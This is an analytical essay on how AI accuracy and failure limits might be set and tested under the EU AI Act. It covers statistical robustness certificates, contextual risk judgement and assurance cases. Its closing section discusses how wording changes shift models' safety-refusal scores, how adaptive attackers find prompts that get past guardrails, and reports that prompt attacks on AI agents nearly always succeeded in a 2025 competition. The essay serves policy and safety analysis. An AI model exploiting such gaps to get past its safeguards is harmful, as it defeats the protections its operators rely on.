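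The retest also needs new cases. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) warns that if certification relied on a fixed test set, nobody could rule out that information from it would leak into training and invalidate the results. An authority could publish the threshold, the domain and the sampling method, but testers would have to draw new applications each time.

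Nessler and colleagues, one of whom works for the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, reached a similar position to Levy and Perl while the AI Act was still a draft. They wanted a domain defined precisely enough for random sampling, minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis, and a test on independent random samples. They objected that "sufficiently representative" is meaningless for a test set unless someone drew it at random from a well-defined distribution after training. They give the example of a kitchen knife, where the useful question is how likely the knife is to fail to cut a vegetable in a private European household. That probability would be different in a commercial kitchen.

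Levy and Perl also want to move responsibility for safety to the developer. They point out that companies now rely on disclaimers and usage guidelines, which leave safety to the user, or on human reviewers, who tend to trust automated decisions when there are many of them. A recruiter who sees only the applications a hiring program passed cannot notice a good one it rejected. The developer can test for such errors before sale and again after each update.

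Levy and Perl's remaining reason is that deciding how many failures are acceptable is a value judgement, which somebody makes even when no law sets a number. At present that judgement may be hidden in a training objective or in a cut-off score that an engineer picked. They want the number and its justification in a public record, where the people affected can contest them. They leave open how the authority should reach its decision, and say that no major jurisdiction has yet begun to set such thresholds. They expect setting them to be particularly hard in areas such as emergency triage, where AI replaces human instinct and there is no accident record from which to derive an acceptable rate. The standard-setters at CEN and CENELEC felt they lacked the standing to set limits for risks to rights. A public authority would have that standing, but it would still have to find a defensible number.

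### How RoMA estimates a rare failure

*RoMA* (Robustness Measurement and Assessment; Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates how often small random changes to one input lead a neural network to a confident wrong answer. It is designed for accidental changes, such as those caused by a scratched camera lens, and does not cover deliberate attacks.

A tester could simply make many changed copies of an input and count the failures, but if failures are very rare, this takes an impractical number of copies. RoMA instead measures how close each copy came to failing and extrapolates from there:

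1. It makes randomly changed copies of an input, such as a photograph of a cat. Levy and Katz used 1,000 copies in their main experiments. No copy may differ from the original by more than a set amount.
2. It runs each copy through the network and records the highest confidence score for any label other than the one the network gave the original. If the network rates a copy 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% frog, RoMA records 20%.
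3. It checks whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It uses the Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to the extremes.
4. If the scores are not normal, it applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln x if λ is zero. Software picks the λ that brings the scores closest to a normal distribution. RoMA then tests again, and if the scores still are not normal it returns "Fail" and gives no estimate.
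5. It works out how many standard deviations separate the average score from a confidence cut-off, such as 60%, and reads off the normal curve what share of scores should lie above the cut-off. If it transformed the scores, it transforms the cut-off in the same way.

In a worked example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 copies of one image. The recorded scores averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of about 0.058, so the cut-off of 0.6 lay 1.74 standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, 95.91% of values fall below that point, so the failure rate estimated with RoMA was about 4.1% per random change. Levy and Perl use δ both for this cut-off, which determines what counts as a failure, and for the acceptance threshold, which determines how many failures are acceptable.

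The choice of cut-off can greatly change the result. Confidence scores normally add up to 100%, so a wrong label that scores above 50% must be the network's answer. Since the average in the example was 0.499, the network must have changed its answer on about half of the copies. RoMA counted only 4.1% as failures because the other wrong answers had less than 60% confidence. Levy and Katz justify the 60% cut-off by saying that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. That may be reasonable for an aircraft instrument, but a hiring program can reject a qualified applicant with only 55% confidence. An authority would need a cut-off of 50% to count such rejections as failures.

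Assuming that scores follow a normal curve reduces the testing the method needs, but the rarer the failure, the more the estimate depends on that assumption. Among 1,000 copies, the highest score will usually lie a little over three standard deviations above the average, while a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to about six. Passing the Anderson-Darling test means only that the test found no significant departure from a normal distribution in the observed scores. It does not show that the curve keeps its shape far beyond them, so it cannot guarantee that the estimates are sound, although Levy and Katz treat it as if it does.

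Before the Box-Cox transformation, the scores were normally distributed for only 1,282 of the 10,000 test images. With it, RoMA produced an estimate in 82% of runs in one experiment and 90% in another. The published averages leave out the failed runs, whose inputs may well behave differently from the rest.

The average estimated failure rates differed widely between categories, with 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. A single figure for the whole system would not show such differences. Levy and Katz suggest that a buyer of a traffic-sign reader could therefore demand a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs.

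### From one input to a class of inputs

RoMA's result applies to one input. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method to a whole output category. It draws random inputs from the category, discards those the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on each of the others and averages the scores.

It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error from having only a sample. For n independent values between a and b, the probability that their average exceeds the true average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²). This bound holds for any distribution, as long as the values lie between a and b.

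Levy and colleagues tested an image classifier with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images per category. Average scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, for which they used only pictures of a single model, the Airbus A320-200. Each category took under 21 minutes to test. The team set the error margin at five percentage points and calculated that the probability of exceeding it was below 0.16% in every category.

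These results would not support a strict certificate. With a five-point margin, a score of 99.91% allows a failure rate of up to about 5.1%, ten times the 0.5% limit in the hiring example. The 0.16% also depends on a favourable choice of range. A local score can lie between 0 and 1, but Levy and colleagues used a range of five standard deviations on either side, based on the observed scores. With the full range, 100 images and a five-point margin, Hoeffding's formula gives 61%, which is too high to provide any assurance.

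gRoMA also measures something narrower than Levy and Perl's description of it as a bound on the system's "true failure rate". Because it tests only inputs that the network already classifies correctly, it measures how stable the right answers are, not how often the answers are right. The image classifier got 6.3% of ordinary test images wrong, yet no category scored below 99.5%. If the hiring program wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, gRoMA would discard those applications before the test began. The program could then earn an almost perfect score as long as small changes to an accepted CV seldom led to a rejection.

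An authority could close this gap by also requiring an accuracy test on a random sample of the whole domain, as Nessler and colleagues propose. If the program wrongly rejected at most 0.3% of applications as submitted, and small changes reversed at most 0.2% of its correct decisions, its failure rate on changed applications would be at most about 0.5%. Measuring stability adds useful information here because an applicant should not be rejected for using a different typeface.

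### How close the estimates came

The best check on RoMA is to compare its estimates with exact failure rates. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for calculating exact rates for small networks. The program keeps splitting the space of possible inputs in half until a formal verifier can prove that each part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe parts. The amount of computation grows so quickly with problem size that the method soon becomes impractical.

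In *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) ran both methods on the same networks. The table converts their robustness scores into failure rates.

| Network | Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Time for exact count | Time for RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 inputs | 20.88% | 20.76% | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Synthetic, 2 inputs | 55.44% | 54.44% | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
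| Synthetic, 2 inputs | 68.20% | 67.94% | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Synthetic, 5 inputs | 10.60% | 9.64% | 44 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Synthetic, 5 inputs | 50.33% | 50.48% | 62 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Synthetic, 5 inputs | 95.35% | 95.41% | 59 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Five aircraft collision-avoidance networks | No result | 0.82% to 2.79% | Stopped after 24 hours | 10 to 15 minutes |

In the original results, RoMA came within one percentage point of the exact figures on six synthetic networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 nodes. Those results do not support Levy and Perl's report that it came within 1% on the 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks. RoMA finished in under 16 minutes on those networks, but the exact count never finished, so there were no exact figures to compare with.

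The evidence for those networks is weaker. Marzari and colleagues also developed an approximate method that gives a range for the failure rate with at least 99% confidence. All five of RoMA's estimates fall within these ranges. For one network, the range was 2.35% to 5.22% and RoMA's estimate was 2.79%. The ranges are 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide, so they would reveal a large error but could not confirm agreement within one point.

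An error of one percentage point matters little when the true failure rate is 55%, but it would decide whether a network met a limit of 0.5%. In the two largest discrepancies, RoMA made the network look safer than it was. None of the exact comparisons involved a failure rate below 10%, but most certificates would concern far lower rates, where the estimate depends most on the normal curve. Natan Levy co-authored all three papers on the tools, so a replication by an unconnected group would strengthen the evidence considerably.

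The language experiments used two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that is tiny by current standards, to classify sentences as expressing a positive or negative opinion. When Levy, Ashrov and Katz made small changes to the numerical representation of the text, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other.

They then imitated typing errors by replacing single characters. The scores were not normally distributed even after the Box-Cox transformation, so RoMA's formal guarantee no longer held. Using 500 changed copies of each of 500 sentences, they still estimated robustness at 94.44% for one version and 93.94% for the other. Because the number of possible single-character replacements is limited, they could also test every replacement in all 1,821 sentences, which gave true values of 94.61% and 93.84%.

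The estimates were close, and they ranked the two versions correctly. But averages over 500 sentences can be accurate even when the errors for individual sentences are large, if those errors cancel out. Levy and Perl accept that, without a normal distribution, a good estimate cannot count as a formal assurance.

### The automatic-braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with a car that brakes automatically when its cameras detect a pedestrian. They set the limit at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of operation, the figure aviation uses for catastrophic failures, and treat it as a budget to divide among different causes of failure. For each cause, they multiply the probability of failure under that condition by an exposure weight, which reflects how often the car meets the condition. The sum must not exceed the limit:

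P(total) ≈ Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Their three conditions are glare from the sun or headlights, a scratched or dirty lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. The noise is always present, so its weight is 1. Levy and Perl give no figures for the other weights. Suppose glare had a weight of 0.1 and scratches 0.001. The authority could then allow a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ under noise, 3 × 10⁻⁹ under glare and 2 × 10⁻⁷ with a scratched lens. After weighting, these add up to 10⁻⁹. The system is allowed to fail more often in rare conditions, and if it exceeds the budget, engineers know which part to improve.

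The developer would sample correctly classified pictures of pedestrians, run RoMA on each with simulated glare, scratches and noise, and use gRoMA to combine the results. If the bound were too high, the developer could retrain the network on the conditions that caused errors, such as certain angles of glare, and test again.

Levy and Perl tested no braking system for this example. They give no sample size or estimated failure rate, and they leave certification of a real system to future work. The example shows how an authority could organise the task, but not that any braking system could pass.

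The units also differ, because RoMA estimates failures per changed picture and the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every misread picture caused a failure, the network could misread only about one in 100 trillion. In practice, one misread picture would rarely stop the car from braking, but consecutive pictures tend to go wrong together. Engineers would need a model of how misread pictures lead to missed pedestrians before they could compare RoMA's result with the limit. They would also have to test combinations of changes, since a scratched lens can make glare much worse. A separate problem is whether any practical test could demonstrate a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

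### Limits that Levy and Perl acknowledge

Where the scores are not normal, Levy and Perl propose that testers either try every input in a small domain or redefine the domain until the scores become normal. For language models, they suggest replacing character errors with changes to the numerical representation of the text, and listing whatever the certificate no longer covers. But applicants do make typing errors, and testers should not narrow a domain that the authority chose to reflect real use just because the scores are not normal. Testers could instead count failures among random copies. This does not require a normal distribution, but it takes many more tests when failures are rare.

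Levy and Perl state that a certificate does not cover inputs outside its domain. They propose a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions while the system is running and switches to a safe action, such as stopping the car. That would help, but the monitor may fail to detect an unfamiliar condition, so it would need testing too. If the domain changes permanently, they require a new certificate.

Random samples can also miss a small group of inputs that cause a catastrophic failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the estimate would then make an unsafe system look safe. They have no full remedy and don't claim to cover attackers who deliberately search for such inputs.

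They leave fairness and explainability to other rules. A hiring program could meet an overall limit of 0.5% even if most of the applicants it wrongly rejected were over 50. An authority could set a separate limit for each age group, but gRoMA would still discard every qualified older applicant whom the program had rejected from the start.

Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding's inequality often overstates the possible error, so some systems that are safe enough would fail. That may be acceptable for dangerous uses. They also describe RoMA and gRoMA as academic tools that, unlike the aviation standards, industry has not adopted or tested over decades. But the case for a public failure limit does not depend on these two tools. An authority that found them unsuitable could keep the first stage and require random-sample testing for the second.

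### A wider deployment certificate

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a pass mark that covers more than failures. An assessor would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with its intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Approval would depend on the lowest of the five scores, so high accuracy could not make up for a missing shutdown mechanism. An authority would issue a digitally signed certificate for one use in one jurisdiction, and could revoke it after an incident or a significant change to the system.

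Effects on third parties include discrimination, which Levy and Perl leave out. But Saparning does not score any real system or specify the tests behind the scores. Two assessors could therefore give the same hiring program different scores, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

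## The case for judging each system in its context

Levy and Perl want an authority to publish a failure limit and a test to settle whether a system meets it. Critics reply that an accuracy figure depends on judgements about which errors matter, so no number fixed in advance can settle what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) describe four choices behind any such figure: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the acceptance threshold. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is partly technical and partly a decision about which harms are tolerable.

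The European Commission's request to the standards bodies also supports judging each system in its context. In it, the Commission treats accuracy as a system's ability to do its intended task and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, the share of answers that are correct.

### Which metric, and how to balance several

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues work through the choices using the example of software that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It would probably be a high-risk AI system, as a medical device that needs third-party assessment. They start from an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%.

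Suppose 10,000 people use a detector and 20 of them have melanoma. A detector that always answers "healthy" is right about the other 9,980, so it is 99.8% accurate, but its recall, the share of real cancers it finds, is zero. Precision, the share of alarms that are real cancers, falls when a detector raises too many false alarms. The table compares this detector with two invented ones, a cautious detector that raises many alarms and a selective one that raises few.

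| | Always "healthy" | Cautious | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 20 | 0 | 18 | 14 |
| False alarms | 0 | 482 | 86 |
| Recall | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | No alarms | 3.6% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.2% | 99.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.6% | 84.6% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sick people and the share of healthy people whom the detector classifies correctly. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. The useless detector scores highest on ordinary accuracy, the cautious one on balanced accuracy, and the selective one on F1. Developers use all three metrics widely, and a provider could meet a threshold on one with a system that does badly on another.

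To choose between the two working detectors, somebody has to decide how many times worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. If that ratio is U, the cautious detector, which misses two cancers and raises 482 false alarms, does a total harm of 2U + 482. The selective detector misses six cancers and raises 86 false alarms, so its total is 6U + 86. The totals are equal when U is 99, so anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the cautious detector. Many people would, since a false alarm usually means an unnecessary examination and some anxiety, while a missed melanoma can kill. But a hospital short of dermatologists would have to find 500 appointments instead of 100, and other patients might wait longer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even assuming such a ratio exists is a moral position, because it puts a patient's death and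 the efficiency of a health service on the same scale.

Combined metrics contain such a ratio even if nobody chose it. In this population, balanced accuracy weights one missed cancer the same as 499 false alarms, because there are 499 healthy people for every sick one. In a clinic where one patient in ten had melanoma, the ratio would be nine. The F score has a setting, β, that is supposed to give recall more weight, and β = 2 conventionally makes recall twice as important as precision. But with these results, β has to exceed about 8 before the cautious detector scores higher. An inspector who knew only that the provider had used β = 5 could hardly tell how many false alarms the provider would accept to find one more cancer.

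For this reason Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see advantages in reporting the metrics separately. They accept that this doesn't remove the judgement, because the provider must then set thresholds for how low recall and precision may each fall.

### Measurement and the threshold

The detectors' scores also depend on who is in the test set. If the set has only 20 cancers and a detector finds 18, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 68% to 99%. If the provider divides the patients by sex, two age groups and two skin tones, the eight groups have an average of 2.5 cancers each, which is far too few to estimate recall reliably for any one group.

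Developers usually address this with stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the training and test data. Balancing several characteristics requires either a very large dataset or a compromise. A compromise might give the test set the right numbers of women and black patients but too few black women, and poor performance for that group could then go unnoticed. The provider decides which characteristics to balance, and some are easy to overlook, such as the device that took the picture. If one patient supplied several pictures, the provider should arguably keep them all in the same set, because it wants to know how the detector handles new patients. That makes it harder to balance the characteristics of individual pictures.

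The threshold then depends on what the detector is used for. In one scenario from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a hospital's dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a general practitioner to notice a suspicious mole. If the detector replaces the dermatologists' checks, it should perform better than they do. If it only supplements visits to the general practitioner, a lower standard may be enough. If it does something nobody did before, the provider has nothing to compare it with and has to judge directly whether the harms are acceptable.

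They conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" across the Act's many uses. This is a convincing argument against a single number for all high-risk systems, but Levy and Perl propose a limit only for one type of system in a defined test domain. An authority could cap both missed cancers and false alarms for detectors that replace a dermatologist, and set looser caps for those that assist a general practitioner. This would take a lot of work, because the authority would have to make all four choices for every distinct use, and make them again when hospitals began using the product differently. The RMF avoids this problem because each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so a hospital that follows it can choose its own value of U.

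### How much risk reduction is enough

Courts and safety regulators have long had to decide when a risk is low enough, usually without a fixed number. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, wanted the Act to draw on that experience. In the common law of negligence, what counts as reasonable depends on the likelihood of the harm, its severity, the cost of precautions, and how much those precautions would reduce the activity's usefulness. In their example, reducing an electrosurgical device's power below the level at which it works would lower one risk but leave patients worse off overall.

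The European Commission's original draft of Article 9 required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from medical device law, where it had already caused trouble. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that let manufacturers weigh costs, and the revised European version excluded economic considerations. The notified bodies' industry group reported that it was no longer clear when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a rule nobody can follow to the letter encourages companies to hide their reasoning.

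One suggested alternative is a test from British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It requires a company to take every precaution except those whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove. When the risk is greater, some regulators require a larger disproportion before a company can leave out a precaution.

The hiring program shows how these tests differ. Suppose its provider could cut wrongful rejections from 0.3% to 0.1% of qualified applications. At 10,000 such applications a month, that would spare 240 people a year. If avoiding each wrongful rejection is worth €1,000, the improvement is worth €240,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require it only if it cost less than that. ALARP would also require it at €300,000, but probably not at €5 million. A literal duty to reduce risk as far as possible would require it at any cost. Applying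 ALARP still takes judgement about what avoiding a wrongful rejection is worth and where between €300,000 and €5 million the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

The final Act is a mixture. Paragraph 3 of Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce, which resembles an amendment from the member states. Paragraph 5 uses the European Parliament's phrase "technically feasible", but omits its proposal that residual risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable. Although the Act does not use the term ALARP, *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* reads the high-risk rules as an ALARP system, and treats "as far as possible", which remains in Article 15's rule on feedback loops, as equivalent to ALARP. The Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices. The ALARP reading makes the Act more workable, and paragraph 3 gives it some support, but a provider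 that relied on it to reject a feasible safety improvement because of its cost would be taking a legal risk.

The two analyses also differ on the "state of the art", which providers must take into account. On the ALARP reading, acceptable residual risk shrinks over time, because a provider falls below the standard if it ignores a better method that its competitors have adopted. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that the standard only rises, since in practice "state of the art" often means little more than good industry practice. They point to Google, which said in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, for fear of falling behind OpenAI.

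### Human performance as a floor

A middle course is to fix the method for setting an accuracy threshold and let the threshold vary. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, proposes that a high-risk AI system should be at least as accurate as the usual alternative. This is the average human, or a conventional technical system if one is commonly used and more accurate. AI systems that already do the task also count, but only at a level of accuracy that has been established for a reasonable time, so that a single exceptional product does not make all its competitors unlawful.

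Under this proposal, a provider that met the floor could receive a presumption of conformity. A provider that fell short could still sell its system if it proved that the benefits to society outweighed the risks of lower accuracy. Where there is no accepted way to measure accuracy, Schnurr would instead judge case by case whether the system is accurate enough to avoid putting its users at risk.

The proposal gives developers a measurable target and explains where it comes from, but it still requires choosing a metric. Suppose dermatologists would find 16 of the 20 melanomas and raise 200 false alarms, an accuracy of 98%. If the metric were ordinary accuracy, the detector that always answers "healthy" would meet the floor and the cautious detector would fail. Schnurr would avoid that absurd result by choosing criteria according to the risks, but neither working detector beats the dermatologists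 on both missed cancers and false alarms. When the two errors are weighed together, the cautious detector does better than the dermatologists only if U is above 141, and the selective one only if U is below 57, so neither meets the floor for values in between.

The human average may also be too lenient a standard. If recruiters wrongly reject many qualified applicants, a hiring program could match them and still do a lot of harm, especially if many employers used it and it rejected the same people everywhere. Schnurr considers requiring systems to outperform humans to offset new risks such as opacity, but finds that such different risks and benefits are hard to weigh against each other. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project, although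 CERRE states that they are not responsible for the content.

### Assurance cases

If judgement can't be avoided, the provider can at least set it out so others can check it. Engineers do this with an assurance case, called a safety case when it concerns safety. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes a standard definition of an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. The method is well established. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in one common notation.

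An assurance case has three main parts. The claim is a statement that can be true or false, the evidence is the test results and other facts, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. For the melanoma detector, the main claim might be that it is safe as an extra check alongside visits to the general practitioner at one hospital. The provider would break this into three smaller claims: that the detector finds enough cancers, that the hospital can see everyone it flags, and that doctors don't stop looking at moles it has cleared. Test results support the first claim, but the second needs figures on appointments and the third needs a study of how doctors behave. A statistical certificate of the kind Levy and Perl propose could be part of the evidence for the first claim, but not for the other two.

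This structure suits both texts, though neither requires it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence and drawing partly on RMF definitions, presents a model case whose top claim is that a system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". A provider could organise its technical documentation under the AI Act in the same way, but it would still need the metrics and thresholds that Article 9 requires it to set before testing. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and Paterson, 2025) calls for sensitivity to context, but also for traceability and effort in proportion to the risk.

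A contextual argument can therefore include numbers. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe the assurance case they are building for a computer model of UK airspace, in which researchers train AI air traffic controllers. The case is meant to show that the model has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". They define each of those words, down to which altitudes the model covers, and list assumptions and justifications alongside the evidence. The metrics and thresholds depend on the use. They don't yet claim to have assured the model. For now, the case sets out the evidence they need and the thresholds it must meet, which is useful to have before testing starts.

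### A worked example: evaluating tenders

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes an assurance case through to a decision. In the government process it studied, two people independently score each supplier's bid and settle differences by discussion or through a moderator. A pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The designers gave the model the bid and the scoring criteria but did not train it on past decisions. Such training would have made it agree with the human reviewer for the wrong reason.

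Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the team couldn't measure a failure rate. It claimed instead that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. To support this, it prepared 200 synthetic tenders and had them reviewed by pairs of humans and by humans paired with the AI. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average, and the human-AI pairs 2.8%. Both figures were below the 5% limit the team had set beforehand. Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence that the new process met the limit, and conclude that the government can safely adopt it while monitoring agreement and fairness.

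The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. In 200 cases, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case, so it gives no real reason to think that the AI made reviews more consistent. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. The claim covers safety and fairness, but the team reports results only for inconsistency. The team also uses the 5% limit in two different ways. In the argument, it limits the difference between the two processes, which would let the AI pair be inconsistent almost 8% of the time. In the results, the team compares it with the AI pair's own inconsistency rate of 2.8%. The team doesn't explain why 5% is acceptable in either use.

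### Whether providers would mark their own work

Without an outside limit, the provider makes all four choices and decides which precautions cost too much. Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour judgement by reasonableness, but they call this a strong objection and accept that commercial providers have an interest in settling every uncertainty in the way that saves them money.

The best reply is that other people can contest a judgement if they can see what went into it. A reader can find the faults in the tender case because the team wrote down its claim, its limit and its figures. Likewise, a hospital that learns only that the selective melanoma detector has an F1 score of 0.23 can do little with the number. If it learns that the detector found 14 of 20 cancers and raised 86 false alarms, it can apply its own value of U and buy a different product. The Act's documentation rules partly support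 this, since they call for separate accuracy figures for particular groups. They don't expressly require providers to report different metrics separately, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the same reasoning may apply.

This reply depends on who gets to read the figures. Under the Act, the hospital receives the instructions for use and authorities can demand the full file, but the patient is entitled to neither. Where providers assess their own systems, as with the hiring program, any dispute will usually begin after the system is on sale. The RMF gives outsiders no right to see anything. A public limit is also easier to enforce, because a challenger only has to show that the system exceeds it. A rejected applicant challenging a contextual judgement would have to show that the provider weighed the risks unreasonably, even though the provider has the data and the experts.

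Fraser and Bello y Villarino would answer the objection by having regulators issue detailed guidance and by giving affected people a say in which risks are acceptable. The European Parliament's draft of Article 9 would have involved experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant", but the final article doesn't include this. Regulators could still combine the two approaches by publishing default limits on missed cancers and false alarms for each use, and requiring any provider that departs from them to prove its system is acceptable anyway. Schnurr's proposal also puts the burden of proof on providers that depart from the default, but its default is the performance of existing alternatives.

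## The case that no test before release is enough

Supporters of a fixed failure limit and supporters of case-by-case judgement both expect evidence gathered before release to settle whether a system is safe enough. A third group doubts that it can, because scores on safety tests are fragile, attackers adapt to whatever the developer has tested, and real use differs from the test. This group wants developers to treat the results as provisional and to keep testing for as long as the system is in use, though few of its members want to abolish testing before release.

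### Scores that depend on wording

Developers often measure a language model's safety with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such a score depends on trivial details. It used AIRBench, a set of 5,694 dangerous requests based on government regulations and company policies. A model gets 1 point for properly refusing a request, and 0 or 0.5 otherwise.

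The team took ten requests from each of 16 categories and wrote each one in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters, punctuation or the sentence that introduced the task, but keeping the request itself the same. Eleven models produced 35,200 responses, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored them.

For most models, the safety score differed by at least five percentage points between the best and worst wordings. The largest gap was 20 points, for Mixtral 8x7B. These figures are gaps between overall scores, although Levy and Perl cite them as the rates at which leading models switch between refusing and complying. They exaggerate the effect of a typical change in wording, because they compare the best and worst of 20 wordings. In the median case, only 11 of 45 pairs of wordings differed significantly, although chance would produce about two. But overall scores can also hide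 changes, because a model might refuse different requests under each wording and still get the same total. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the experiment can't show how sensitive current models are.

Stanovsky and colleagues compare benchmarks with crash tests. Engineers understand the physics well enough to say that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of which changes to an input will leave a language model's behaviour unchanged. Models also learn shortcuts, patterns in the data that happen to accompany the right answers, so they can do well on a benchmark without being able to do the task. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, found that a rapidly growing number of researchers were questioning how benchmarks define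 and measure safety.

Gadi Perl co-wrote both *Beyond Benchmarks* and the proposal for statistical certificates, but the two are hard to reconcile as written. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that nobody can reliably measure or limit the risk that a model which passed its benchmark will prove unsafe after release. In the later proposal, Levy and Perl offer a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the true failure rate. Both claims can be right only if they are read more narrowly, to mean that a random sample with many wordings can bound the risk within its own test domain, but a benchmark with one fixed wording cannot. Read this way, the experiment is a reason to improve testing.

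A better test could still miss a high error rate at one employer. Suppose the hiring program runs on a language model, and each employer writes its own instructions for it. The provider tests the instructions of 20 employers. The program wrongly rejects 0.1% of qualified applicants under 19 sets of instructions and 8% under the other. The average is just under 0.5%, so the program meets a limit of 0.5% despite the 8% rate at one employer. The provider could apply the limit to each set of instructions separately, but it can't test instructions that employers haven't written yet.

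### Attackers who adapt

Random sampling is even less informative about the risk from people who look for failures on purpose. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a test with 1,000 random prompts has only a 0.1% chance of including one. An attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it and share it.

Vassilev (2026), a senior scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that developers can never close every gap of this kind. The paper, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, concerns guardrails, which are the filters, rules and other controls that stop a model from answering prohibited requests. Its argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

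The proof follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It treats guardrails as a checker, a program that confirms a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. The steps are as follows:

1. If prompts can be of any length, a policy blocks infinitely many of them, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt without changing what it asks for.
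2. Choose a number n, and take the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Write a search program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement.
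4. The search program is short. The only part that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. The rest has a fixed length, say 10,000 bits.
5. Suppose the checker confirmed the statement for some prompt. The search program, with about 10,020 bits, would then output a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never confirms the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

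Real models accept prompts only up to a certain length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second version of the proof for this case and points out that nobody has the resources to test that many prompts.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but the proof does not establish this. What the checker cannot confirm is a fact about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is dangerous or whether a filter would stop it. A filter could block every dangerous prompt without being able to prove anything about program lengths. For example, a single rule that blocks all prompts would do this, though the filter would be useless. To show that every useful set of guardrails has a gap, a proof would also need to specify which harmless prompts the guardrails must let through.

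The practical claim has better support from experience. Vassilev cites a large public competition in 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, so a provider would be unwise to claim that a language model can withstand every attack. The AI Act doesn't require that claim. Article 15 requires security measures appropriate to the risks, which a provider can take without promising that no attack will ever succeed.

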